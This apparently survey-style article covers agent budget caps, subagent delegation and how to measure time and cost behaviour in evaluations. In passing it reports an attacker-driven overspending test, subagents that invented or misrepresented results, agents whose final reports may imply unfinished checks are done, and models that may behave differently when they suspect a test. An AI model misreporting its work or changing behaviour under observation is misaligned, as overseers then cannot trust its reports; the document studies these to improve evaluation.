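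The agent made more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. If it spent at a steady rate, someone who checked the bill every ten minutes could have missed more than $8,000 of spending between checks. A hard cap of $100 would have stopped the run after about 30 calls, or roughly seven seconds.

Neither account mentions a budget the agent was told to respect, so the case doesn't show an agent ignoring one. A countdown might not have helped, because an agent that expects the next attempt to succeed has a reason to spend a little more every time. Churchill recommends that the harness check the total before each paid action and refuse any that would push the total over the limit. When an agent can't resolve a tool failure, it should stop and pass the problem to a person.

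Attackers can deliberately make agents overspend. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports on a test by the security company Forcepoint, in which a simulated research agent consulted a source that always returned more related topics to investigate. Without limits, the agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on how deeply it could follow topics and an automatic stop for sudden bursts of new tasks, it made one call and spent two cents.

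The size of that difference means little because Forcepoint set both the price of a call and the maximum of 500. An agent that stops after one call has not done its research either. The test is still a useful example of an agent overspending by following its instructions. It was told to investigate related topics, and each new topic looked like part of the job.

Costs can also rise without any single request looking unusual. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, describes a conversation in which a turn costs about a tenth of a cent at first and about 50 cents by turn 100, because the agent keeps reprocessing a growing context. According to SC Media, such a conversation can stay within every per-request limit while the total across many sessions reaches hundreds of dollars.

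People watching an agent may have trouble noticing any of this. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* notes that the model writes fewer progress updates than Fable 5 during long series of tool calls, so users can go minutes without one. By default, the short notes it writes between calls are blank when the developer's software receives them. Unless the developer changes that setting, users may be unable to tell whether the agent is making progress or repeating a failed step.

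### Caps that pause a run

Anthropic's service for hosting agents lets developers set an enforced dollar cap on a single session. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates the feature with an agent that writes a report on a software market. The agent can search the web and is instructed to continue until it is confident that the report is complete. Avilla deliberately set the cap at ten cents.

The agent made 11 tool calls, 10 of them web searches, before the cap paused it. It had spent 12 cents and written none of the report. The agent overspent because the service checks the total between requests to the model, so the request that crosses the limit still finishes. Churchill's proposed check before each action would avoid this, but the cost of the action must be known in advance. That is possible for a service with a fixed price per call, but much harder for a response of unknown length.

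A paused session keeps its files and conversation. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed on its own, wrote the report and finished at $1.83, about 18 times the original cap. Pausing is often better than ending a run because a developer who sets the cap too low loses some time but doesn't have to pay for the same searches again. The service can also notify another program when a session reaches its cap, which can then decide whether the work is worth more money.

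A model that usually paces itself well still needs a hard cap, because a few bad runs can account for most of the cost. Suppose an agent finishes 9,999 jobs for $2 each, then gets into a loop on one more and spends $50,000. That job costs two and a half times as much as all the others together. A $10 cap would have stopped it at little more than $10 without affecting the others. Better pacing might make such loops rarer, but it wouldn't limit how much a loop could cost.

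An agent's pacing also depends on its understanding of the situation. A countdown that restarts after compaction, a tool that keeps failing or a web page written by an attacker can distort that understanding. A spending cap enforced by the harness still works when this happens, as long as the harness measures spending correctly.

A hard cap on its own is a poor way to manage ordinary work. Avilla's agent produced nothing with its first 12 cents because it was still gathering sources when the cap stopped it. A realistic advisory budget set below the cap gives an agent a chance to stop searching and write up what it has found.

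Developers also need to know what the cap counts. Avilla explains that a session's total covers the model's tokens at public list prices, including tokens that subagents use. It doesn't include other companies' charges for services the agent calls. If most of the accounting agent's $50,000 had gone on such charges, a cap on token costs would have stopped the loop much later than a cap on total spending. A session cap also applies to only one session, so a scheduled job that starts 1,000 sessions with a $10 cap on each could still spend about $10,000. A company therefore also needs a limit on its total spending.

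## When agents start, wait for and stop subagents

Subagents can help a lead agent finish sooner, but they use more tokens, mainly because each one starts without the lead agent's context. The lead agent has to write a brief, and the subagent has to read the relevant files or web pages itself. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which describes a harness for web research, reports that subagents given only a simple instruction tended to search aimlessly or recheck facts the lead agent had already confirmed.

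*LAMaS* (2026), a platform for coordinating agents, notes that every call adds to the total cost, while the total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. An extra subagent nearly always adds cost, but it saves time only if it shortens that path.

### An illustration: twelve checks in forty minutes

Suppose an agent has to run twelve independent checks on a program. Each check takes 10 minutes and 50,000 tokens. Delegating adds 5 minutes in total, for briefing the subagents and combining their results, and 40,000 tokens per subagent. The deadline is in 40 minutes and the budget is 780,000 tokens. If the agent delegates, it runs no checks itself.

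| Subagents | Most checks any one agent runs | Minutes | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 120 | 600,000 | Too slow |
| 3 | 4 | 45 | 720,000 | Too slow |
| 4 | 3 | 35 | 760,000 | Within both limits |
| 5 | 3 | 35 | 800,000 | Over budget |
| 6 | 2 | 25 | 840,000 | Over budget |
| 12 | 1 | 15 | 1,080,000 | Over budget |

The budget allows only four subagents. A fifth would use another 40,000 tokens and save no time, because at least one subagent would still have three checks to run. To choose the right number, the lead agent needs a good forecast of how long each check will take. If it expected 15 minutes per check, it would think it needed six subagents to meet the deadline, and would go 60,000 tokens over budget.

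Now suppose that briefing takes 3 of the 5 extra minutes and combining takes the other 2. All four subagents should finish at minute 33. Three do, but the fourth is still running its last check. The lead agent has 20,000 tokens to spare and must start combining the results by minute 38. It has three options:

- **Wait.** If the late subagent keeps using 5,000 tokens a minute, it will use up the spare tokens by minute 37. If it is only waiting for a test program to finish, it uses almost none, and the lead agent can wait until minute 38.
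- **Start the check again.** A new subagent would need at least 10 minutes and about 90,000 tokens, so this is no longer possible.
- **Stop the subagent and report a gap.** The lead agent can deliver eleven results on time and name the missing check. This works only if the late subagent has already saved or reported its two finished checks.

A sensible lead agent would find out what the late subagent was doing, wait a few minutes if it seemed close to finishing, and then stop it and report the missing result. A user who needs all twelve results might prefer a late report, but an agent that keeps waiting makes that choice without asking the user. Judging whether the subagent is close to finishing may be the hardest part, since models in *BAGEN* kept predicting success late into runs that failed.

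Research on subagents addresses whether agents delegate more than they used to, whether delegating saves time, and whether agents delegate more or less depending on the time or budget they have left. These are separate questions, because an agent could start more subagents than its predecessors without finishing sooner, or save time while ignoring its budget.

### Whether agents delegate more than before

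*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a product in which a lead agent sends subagents to search the web. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. At the overhead in the illustration, that would use two million tokens before any subagent did useful work. Agents also kept searching when they already had enough results, and vague briefs led subagents to repeat one another's searches.

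Anthropic found that agents struggled to judge how much effort a question needed, so it put rules in the prompt. Under these rules, a simple factual question needed one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents. Anthropic reports that the rules helped keep agents from putting too much effort into simple questions, but it gives no before-and-after counts. The rules depend only on the question, so they would call for the same number of subagents with five minutes left as with an hour.

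More recently, Anthropic has told developers that Fable 5 starts parallel subagents more readily than earlier models and manages them more dependably. Its guide encourages developers to use subagents often, but also to give explicit guidance on when to delegate. The guide has no counts either, but *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, does. It gave models 160 accounting tasks in a harness that let them delegate.

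| Model | Runs with at least one subagent | Subagents per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 |

Fable 5 started at least 50% more subagents than Opus 4.8, which supports Anthropic's description. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that Anthropic's models delegate more than before, but not that agents in general do, since models from other companies differed widely and two of them rarely delegated.

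Delegating more did not reliably improve the work. Benchek and colleagues also ran the models in a simpler harness without subagents, and scores averaged only 1.2 percentage points higher in the harness with subagents. Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 delegated heavily, but their scores changed by less than a point. Only Grok 4.5 improved clearly, by 7.5 points. The two harnesses differed in other ways, including a guard against repeated tool calls, so even that gain may not have come from the subagents.

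### Whether delegation saves time

The strongest reports of time savings come from research tasks that divide naturally into separate searches. Anthropic says that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. That figure combines the effects of two changes: the lead agent began starting three to five subagents at once, and each subagent began using several tools at once. Parallel tool calls alone might have produced part of the saving.

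This saving required many more tokens. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its systems with several agents used about fifteen times as many. That suggests adding subagents multiplied token use by nearly four, although the two kinds of system may have handled different questions. Anthropic also warned in 2025 that most coding tasks offer fewer opportunities for parallel work than research does.

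Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested this on 354 coding tasks. They ran each task with and without subagents enabled, using GPT-5.4 in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code. For four of their five benchmarks, the table shows the average time in minutes without subagents, the average time with them, and the ratio of tokens used with subagents to tokens used without them.

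| Tasks | Codex | Tokens | Claude Code | Tokens | Kimi Code | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing one problem) | 4.5 → 5.1 | 2.5× | 17.5 → 27.8 | 2.1× | 11.5 → 12.3 | 1.0× |
| RepoZero (rewriting code in another language) | 6.3 → 7.2 | 2.8× | 29.0 → 39.3 | 1.7× | 17.1 → 19.3 | 1.6× |
| NL2Repo (building a project from a description) | 9.4 → 9.9 | 2.8× | 34.3 → 39.0 | 1.3× | 18.4 → 24.4 | 1.2× |
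| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program) | 23.4 → 24.9 | 2.9× | 38.7 → 38.9 | 1.0× | 40.1 → 39.9 | 1.9× |

Runs with subagents took longer in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Kimi Code on ProgramBench, where runs averaged about 40 minutes with or without subagents. Li and colleagues describe one ProgramBench run with a 40-minute limit, so most of Kimi Code's runs probably reached that limit, and the comparison is weak evidence of whether subagents slow it down.

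A longer run can still be worthwhile if it produces better work. Codex completed 15 of the 26 NL2Repo tasks with subagents and 9 without. Claude Code completed two more with subagents, while Kimi Code completed three fewer. But on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is a single repair, subagents lowered Claude Code's success rate from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%. Codex scored 71% either way. Claude Code and Kimi Code ran in special modes that switch on parallel subagents, so these losses may reflect the modes as much as how the models would choose to delegate.

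Running more subagents at once doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as lead agents that could delegate but not use tools themselves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

To measure the time saved, Gao and colleagues divided the time the same work would take in sequence by the actual time. This ratio can overstate the benefit of delegation. If two subagents run the same ten-minute search in parallel, the ratio is two, although one agent could have done the search once in the same ten minutes. Comparing with a single agent that does the whole task, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

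The structure of a task probably explains much of the disagreement. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's run as a network of dependent steps and looks for connections whose removal would split it into independent parts. Subagents tended to help when these connections were sparse, while a single agent often did better when the steps were tightly coupled. Adding subagents, or letting them start their own, did not reliably help. Delegation can therefore save a lot of time on wide searches, but the coding results give little reason to expect a saving in general.

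### Waiting for subagents and stopping them

The harness partly determines how long a lead agent waits for its subagents. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the lead agent had to wait for a whole group of subagents to finish before it could continue. It could not redirect them while they worked, and one slow search could delay the whole system.

Newer harnesses can let the lead agent keep working while its subagents run. Anthropic recommends that the tool for starting a subagent return immediately, with the result arriving in a later message and a separate tool for waiting. On coding tasks with Fable 5.1, this reduced average completion time without much change in quality, tokens or cost. Anthropic says that the model "still often waits", and that the savings come from the runs in which it does other work, but gives no figures for how often it does other work or how much time that saves.

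An idle lead agent can waste tokens. In the illustration, if the lead agent ran three checks itself, it would need only three subagents to finish in 35 minutes, and the job would use 720,000 tokens instead of 760,000. But the lead agent sometimes has to wait, for example when its next step depends on a subagent's answer. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes a prompt designed to avoid that situation. It tells the agent to do urgent work itself if its next step depends on the result, and to delegate side tasks that can run in the meantime.

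Li and colleagues describe a run in which the lead agent spent all its remaining time waiting for subagents. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. After writing the shared code, the lead agent divided 22 commands among 20 subagents at minute 17.5 and waited for all of them to finish. It assumed that subagents could run for two hours, although only 22.5 minutes remained. Two subagents reported back, at minutes 22.3 and 26.7, but the lead agent did nothing more. The deadline cut off the other 18.

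Five of those 18 had already written code to the shared folder, so some of their work survived. The program built successfully but lacked several commands, and it passed 92 of 440 tests. That was well above Kimi Code's average on ProgramBench, which was below 2% of tests with or without subagents. The division of work was reasonable, but the lead agent left no time to collect the results, fill the gaps and test the program.

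Harnesses offer several ways to prevent this. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, Codex gives the model separate tools to start, message, resume, wait for and close subagents. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, gives each subagent a deadline and then one final turn to report what it has. With such a deadline of 15 minutes, the seqtk subagents would have reported by about minute 33, leaving the lead agent roughly seven minutes to put the program together.

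*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent that exhausts its budget pauses and returns control to the lead agent, which also sees the remaining budgets. By contrast, the accounting harness that Benchek and colleagues used cancels any active subagents when the whole run reaches its token limit, without letting them report. The lead agent then gets one last turn to answer, with only the results it collected before the limit.

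These are all ways for a harness or a lead agent to stop a subagent. There is much less evidence about how often lead agents choose to stop a late subagent, or whether those decisions are good.

### Training for a short critical path

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 specifically to coordinate subagents. As the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains, the company used reinforcement learning to train the lead agent while keeping the subagents' model fixed. Many of the training tasks were too large for one agent to finish within its step limit, which favoured delegation without telling the model to delegate. The reward had three parts:

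reward = λ₁ × reward for starting subagents + λ₂ × rate at which subagents finish + quality of the result

The first part discourages the lead agent from falling back on doing everything itself, which Moonshot AI calls "serial collapse". The second discourages it from starting many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ both fall to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result matters.

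Moonshot AI also limited the length of runs by counting critical steps instead of all steps:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (lead agent's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

Suppose each check in the illustration takes ten steps, and the lead agent uses one step to start the subagents and one to write the report. With four subagents, the total is 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps. Adding a fifth subagent leaves the total at 32. With twelve subagents, it falls to 12.

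This measure therefore favours twelve subagents, even though they would use 1,080,000 tokens, because it counts only the longest-running subagent in each stage. It also treats every step as equally long, so reading a file counts the same as waiting four minutes for a test suite. While the reward for finishing subagents still has weight, it may also discourage a lead agent from stopping a late subagent when stopping it would be best.

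The results were strong on the kind of task the training favoured. On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, Kimi K2.5 reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster with subagents than alone, and its final score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to 7 units, while the time with subagents grew from 0.6 to 1.6. The report calls the time with subagents nearly constant, although it more than doubled.

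Moonshot AI's post announcing the model, *Kimi K2.5*, describes the same 3-to-4.5-fold saving as a reduction in critical steps that shortens running time. It also reports that running time fell by 80% in internal tests and that the model can direct up to 100 subagents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot AI has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

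Moonshot AI's results may be consistent with those of Li and colleagues. Moonshot AI measured how long an agent took to reach a given score on a search task, while Li and colleagues measured how long coding agents ran before they stopped. An agent with subagents could reach a given score sooner and still run longer because it kept working afterwards.

Other projects from 2026 put the trade-off between time, cost and quality directly into their training objectives:

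- **LAMaS:** As *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, this system minimises expected running time while keeping expected accuracy above a chosen floor. It targets the penalty for slowness at steps on the critical path. In the illustration, that would be the late subagent and not the three that finished on time.
- **AOrchestra:** *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a lead agent whose objective weighs task performance against λ × cost. The cost can include tokens, tool calls, time or money, and λ sets how much it matters.
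- **Uno-Orchestra:** The system in *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) learns whether to split up a task, and which model should handle each part, under an explicit cost budget.
- **INFRAMIND:** In *INFRAMIND* (2026), the budget is a deadline in seconds. A trained planner chooses the number of agents, their roles and how they are connected, using the question, the deadline and how busy the computers are.

A fixed penalty λ on resource use differs from a budget because a fifth subagent adds the same penalty whether the lead agent has two million tokens left or 50,000. To respond to a shrinking budget, the lead agent needs to know how much remains, or λ has to rise as the budget runs down.

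INFRAMIND comes closer to this because its planner considers the deadline when it chooses the number of agents, but it makes that choice when the question arrives. A second trained component decides how to run each step as the remaining time falls, for example whether to ask for a quick answer or longer reasoning. A specialised planner's choices don't show what a general model such as Fable 5 would do with the same information.

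### Whether agents adjust delegation to what is left

The observation closest to ordinary use comes from Cognition, which noticed that Sonnet 4.5 made many parallel tool calls when its context window was fairly empty and became more cautious as the window filled. Cognition took this as a sign that the model had learned to anticipate how much text its calls would produce. It linked this to "context anxiety", since parallel calls fill the window faster.

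Cognition gives no counts, and the change could also come from the order of the work. An agent often begins by reading many files, which it can do in parallel, and later makes edits that depend on one another. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to give the model the same step of a task with different amounts of room left.

The observation is also about tool calls, not subagents. Results from parallel tool calls go into the lead agent's own context window, while most of what a subagent reads stays in a separate one. An agent running out of context space might therefore sensibly make fewer parallel calls and start more subagents. Starting more subagents is usually the wrong response if the agent is short of money.

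Li and colleagues found that agents started more subagents on harder tasks. This shows that agents adjust somewhat to the difficulty of the work, but not whether they adjust to their budget, since a harder task can call for more subagents whatever the budget. In at least one case, the seqtk run, the lead agent adjusted poorly to the time available. It planned around a two-hour limit when it had less than 23 minutes left.

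No published study appears to have counted how many subagents a general-purpose lead agent starts on the same task with different amounts of budget left. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek and colleagues varied the budget from $1 to $50 per task and showed the models how many tokens remained, but only in the harness without subagents. They counted subagents in the other harness, where they didn't vary the budget.

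Combining the two would be informative because the budgets differ so much. For Fable 5, $1 bought about 71,000 tokens and $50 about 3.6 million. At the overhead in the illustration, $1 would cover one subagent and leave little for the work. If Fable 5 still started about five subagents per task at $1, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't adjust its delegation to its budget.

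## How to measure time and budget behaviour in an evaluation

To find out whether a budget changes how an agent behaves, a researcher has to give the same agent the same task many times and change only the budget. Benchek and colleagues did this with token budgets. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) did it with time in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. They reran some of the tasks with a different limit.

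| Agent and task | Hours allowed | Average hours worked | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, designing an aircraft | 4 | 1.2 | 0.434 |
| | 8 | 2.5 | 0.545 |
| | 16 | 8.9 | 0.624 |
| Opus 5.5, forecasting storm surges | 4 | 2.3 | 0.466 |
| | 8 | 3.4 | 0.535 |
| GLM-5.3, designing an aircraft | 8 | 1.6 | 0.153 |
| | 16 | 1.6 | 0.149 |

None of these runs reached its limit, so cutoffs can't explain the differences. Most of Opus's runs with an eight-hour limit finished within four hours. The limit in the instructions changed how long Opus worked and how well it did, while GLM-5.3 behaved the same either way. This is good evidence that a stated limit can change behaviour. But Cole and colleagues used only one unit, and the agents could always work out how much time was left, so the experiment can't show how much a countdown matters.

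### Varying the limit and what the agent sees

A fuller experiment would vary the size of the limit, its unit and the information the agent gets. To set comparable limits in seconds, tokens and dollars, the researcher should first run each task several times without a limit. If a typical run uses 400,000 tokens, takes 20 minutes and costs $4, the limits could be set at a quarter, one and four times each figure, which would make the token limits 100,000, 400,000 and 1.6 million.

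Each run should have a limit in only one unit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives agents ten hours and five million tokens together, which is closer to ordinary use but makes it harder to tell which limit an agent responded to. Token limits also need a counting rule. *Agent in a Bottle* counts cached input at a tenth of the rate for new input, while *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts it in full. A request that resends 100,000 cached tokens therefore uses 10,000 tokens of the first budget and 100,000 of the second.

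At each size and in each unit, the agent would get one of four kinds of information:

| What the agent sees | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Nothing, although the harness enforces the limit | Whether behaviour differs for reasons other than knowing the limit |
| The limit, stated once | Whether the agent keeps track of its own spending |
| A live countdown | Whether a running figure changes its choices |
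| A countdown that differs from the true limit | Whether it follows the display or its own estimate |

The false countdown can take two forms. In one, the true limit is 400,000 tokens but the countdown starts at 100,000. If the agent behaves like agents that really have 100,000, it is following the display. In the other, the prompt correctly states a limit of 400,000, but the countdown falls twice as fast as the agent uses tokens. After 100,000 tokens, it shows 200,000 left instead of 300,000. An agent with a good estimate of its own token use might notice the mismatch and rely on its estimate.

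Cutoffs can distort the results. An agent cut off at 100,000 tokens will start fewer subagents than one cut off at 1.6 million because its run is shorter. The researcher should also compare what agents do in their first 100,000 tokens, before any cutoff applies. In that span, agents that know nothing about the limit should behave the same whatever the limit is. If they don't, either the limit has leaked to them or the difference is due to chance.

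Three sizes, three units and four kinds of information make 36 conditions. With 20 tasks and five repeats, that is 3,600 runs per model. Opus 5.5 cost about $76 per attempt in *OWE-Bench*, and at that price the experiment would cost about $270,000 for one model. Shorter tasks would be much cheaper, and starting with token limits alone would cut the total to 1,200 runs per model.

### What to record

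The harness should log every subagent that the lead agent starts or stops, along with the time and the remaining budget. It should also distinguish a subagent that the lead agent stopped from one that finished, crashed or hit a cutoff.

Unspent budget is easy to measure but harder to interpret. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents six days and $3,000 of model use to write a research paper. In both runs, the agent spent less than half the money, although it could check its budgets at any time and the AI reviewers it consulted were still mostly rejecting its drafts. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

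When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. The Codex harness restarted Sol whenever it stopped with budget remaining, so this result doesn't show that Sol is less inclined to stop early. *When Agents Slow Down* also resumes sessions that end before their token target. Resuming lets researchers compare agents at equal spending, but they need to record the first stop separately.

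Resuming a finished run can also show whether the agent stopped too soon. Cole and colleagues started new runs with one more hour to improve finished work on two tasks, and the average score rose by only half a point out of 100, which could be due to chance. The agents in these runs had the finished work but not the earlier conversation, so an agent that had kept going might have done better.

The researcher can check the final report against the log, as Zhang and colleagues did in *AgentDecept*. Suppose an agent has completed nine of twelve checks. In its report, it might name the missing three, vaguely describe the work as mostly done, or imply that all twelve are complete. Subagents' reports need the same comparison. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results, and the lead agent caught all five.

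An agent that gives a wrong report may sincerely overrate its work rather than be hiding a failure. When Cole and colleagues asked models to predict how their finished work would score on hidden tests, the predictions were too high by an average of 21 points. A measure of candour should therefore focus on omissions the agent had evidence of, such as a check it never ran.

### A slope for delegation

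As an illustration, suppose the median number of subagents is 2 with a budget of 100,000 tokens, 4 with 400,000 and 8 with 1.6 million. The log-log slope works like the within-task slope in *AgentTime*:

slope = log(8 / 2) / log(1,600,000 / 100,000) = log 4 / log 16 = 0.5

A slope of 0 would mean that the agent starts two subagents whatever its budget. A slope of 1 would mean that the number of subagents grows in proportion to the budget, from 2 to 8 to 32. At a slope of 0.5, the number of subagents doubles each time the budget quadruples, so the budget per subagent also grows, from 50,000 tokens to 200,000.

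The formula fails if the median is zero, because zero has no logarithm. Adding one to every count avoids this but changes the answer. The medians in the illustration would become 3, 5 and 9, and the slope would fall to 0.4. It is better to report how often the agent delegates at all, and to estimate the slope with a regression designed for counts, which can handle zeros.

A positive slope doesn't show good judgment, because an agent can respond to its budget and still start far too many subagents. For example, medians of 20, 40 and 80 subagents also give a slope of 0.5. Even two subagents may be too many for the smallest budget. In the earlier illustration of twelve checks, each subagent added 40,000 tokens of overhead, so two would leave 20,000 of a 100,000-token budget for the checks.

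The best slope also depends on the unit. An agent needs six subagents to finish the twelve checks in 25 minutes, but only three to finish them in 45. Ignoring the token budget, the best slope for the deadline would therefore be about −1.2. If a task has only four independent parts, starting eight subagents is wasteful at any budget.

To test whether an agent chooses the right number of subagents, the researcher could run the task at every budget with the number fixed at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and find which number gives the best score at each budget. The researcher could then let the agent choose the number itself and measure how far its score falls below the best one.

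### Confounds and remedies

Serving speed is the most obvious problem for limits in seconds, because an agent gets less done in ten minutes when the provider is busy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives no exact running times for agents because these times vary so much between providers and setups. Evaluators can address the problem by running the conditions in random order and logging the speed of every request. Cole and colleagues ran the four-hour and eight-hour storm-surge tests at the same time, but ran the sixteen-hour aircraft tests three days after the eight-hour ones, which weakens that comparison. A simulated clock that advances with each token would remove the problem but make the test less realistic.

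Tool latency has a similar effect, so the harness should record delays from the model, the tools and the surrounding software separately. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) points out that a time limit also doesn't account for parallel work, since several agents can use far more computing than one in the same ten minutes. Where possible, the harness should keep each tool's delay the same in every condition and give subagents enough computing power that their test programs don't slow one another down.

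Retries can use time or money without adding anything to the agent's context. A harness might wait two minutes for a failed request, then resend it, while the agent sees only the eventual reply. The researcher should log every retry and decide in advance whether failed requests count against the limit and when to repeat a run. When an outage interrupted 49 storm-surge runs, Cole and colleagues repeated the whole batch under a rule they had written before seeing any scores. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reran any attempt in which a single model request exceeded 90 minutes. This removes technical failures, but it could also remove runs in which the model was thinking for a long time.

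In a condition meant to give the agent no information about time, the agent may still get it from cues such as file dates and build logs. The harness should remove or freeze these cues as far as possible and log any attempt to read the time. Giving the agent a clock that it must choose to check should be a separate condition, because some agents will check it more often than others.

Hidden caps can make an agent seem to ignore the limit under study. In the aircraft task, agents also had only twelve test flights. Opus typically submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last flight, often with hours left. In one run, it explained that further changes "would be hard to validate". A researcher who looked only at the clock would conclude that Opus stopped early and miss that it had no test flights left. The researcher should list every limit on turns, output, context and tools, and record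 which one the agent reached first. For *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the original benchmarks' time caps and budgets.

Reasoning effort affects both spending and persistence. Kirgis and colleagues found that in trial runs with reasoning off, Opus 4.8 submitted poor papers within a few days instead of working closer to the deadline. They also improved the harness before the main runs, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. An evaluation should keep reasoning effort fixed while it varies the budget, then repeat some runs at another effort setting.

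The harness can also affect results. In the business simulation *CEO-Bench*, Chen and colleagues found that Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex took far fewer turns per simulated day than in a simple harness, and did worse. On software tasks, METR (2026) found no clear difference in ability between Claude Code or Codex and its own harnesses, but it used the older models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Comparing budgets within one harness keeps differences between harnesses from being mistaken for effects of the budget. Repeating the comparison in a second harness shows whether the result holds beyond the first.

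Harder tasks often come with larger budgets, and Li and colleagues found that agents start more subagents on harder tasks. A slope calculated across different tasks would therefore combine the effects of difficulty and budget. Running every task at every budget separates them.

A model's belief that it is being tested is harder to control. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended automated runs by offering further help, such as saving its changes, although no user was there. Another model might recognise the test and conclude that the stated cost doesn't matter, or work unusually hard. A false countdown could itself arouse suspicion. The prompt should therefore give a plausible reason for the limit, and only the limit should change between conditions. The researcher can also search transcripts for remarks about testing, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Telling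 some agents that they are in a test would show how much this belief could affect their behaviour.

### How limits change capability scores

Limits also affect evaluations that don't test budgeting. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger token budgets than usual. The table shows the average gain over budgets at the upper end of the usual range.

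| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised to | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

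The gains varied widely between models, and some of the improvement came from extra attempts. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and on every benchmark except HealthBench, one correct answer earned full credit. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it wasn't.

Low token limits especially affect long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would need. For about 8% of AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, agents succeeded only with budgets of at least ten million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised success on AISI's cybersecurity tests by roughly the same amount, so each further gain takes more extra tokens than the last.

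Raising the limit doesn't always help an agent that keeps reaching it. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an anonymous "Model E" regularly used up its token budget on a set of cybersecurity tasks, yet much larger budgets hardly raised its success rate. METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed.

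The limit can also decide which model comes first. Cole and colleagues ran their full benchmark at different fractions of the usual time, with these average scores out of 100:

| Fraction of the usual time | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 1/8 | 22.1 | 27.6 | 14.4 | 26.6 |
| 1/4 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
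| Full | 54.6 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 41.2 |

Astra and Sol used nearly all the time at every limit. Fable stopped after 82% to 88% of the time and Opus after 60% to 75%, so both Claude models left time unused even when they had only a few minutes. The time limit can also change which kinds of task a model does best on. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), raising Kimi K3's limit from 45 to 180 minutes almost tripled its overall score and made one of its weaker groups of tasks its strongest.

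A low score may mean that the limit cut the agent off or that the agent stopped by itself. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of unsolved runs ran out of time, and a smaller share ended early. By contrast, 91% of the main *OWE-Bench* runs ended with the agent's own submission, and 59% ended that way with more than a tenth of the time left. METR also looks for a burst of submissions near the limit, which could mean that agents short of tokens "panic" and submit whatever they have.

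Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats late work. *OWE-Bench* stops a late run and grades what it has produced, whereas *TML-Bench* (2026) records a timeout even if the agent has already saved a submission. An evaluation should therefore report its rule for late work and how each run ended, alongside the score.

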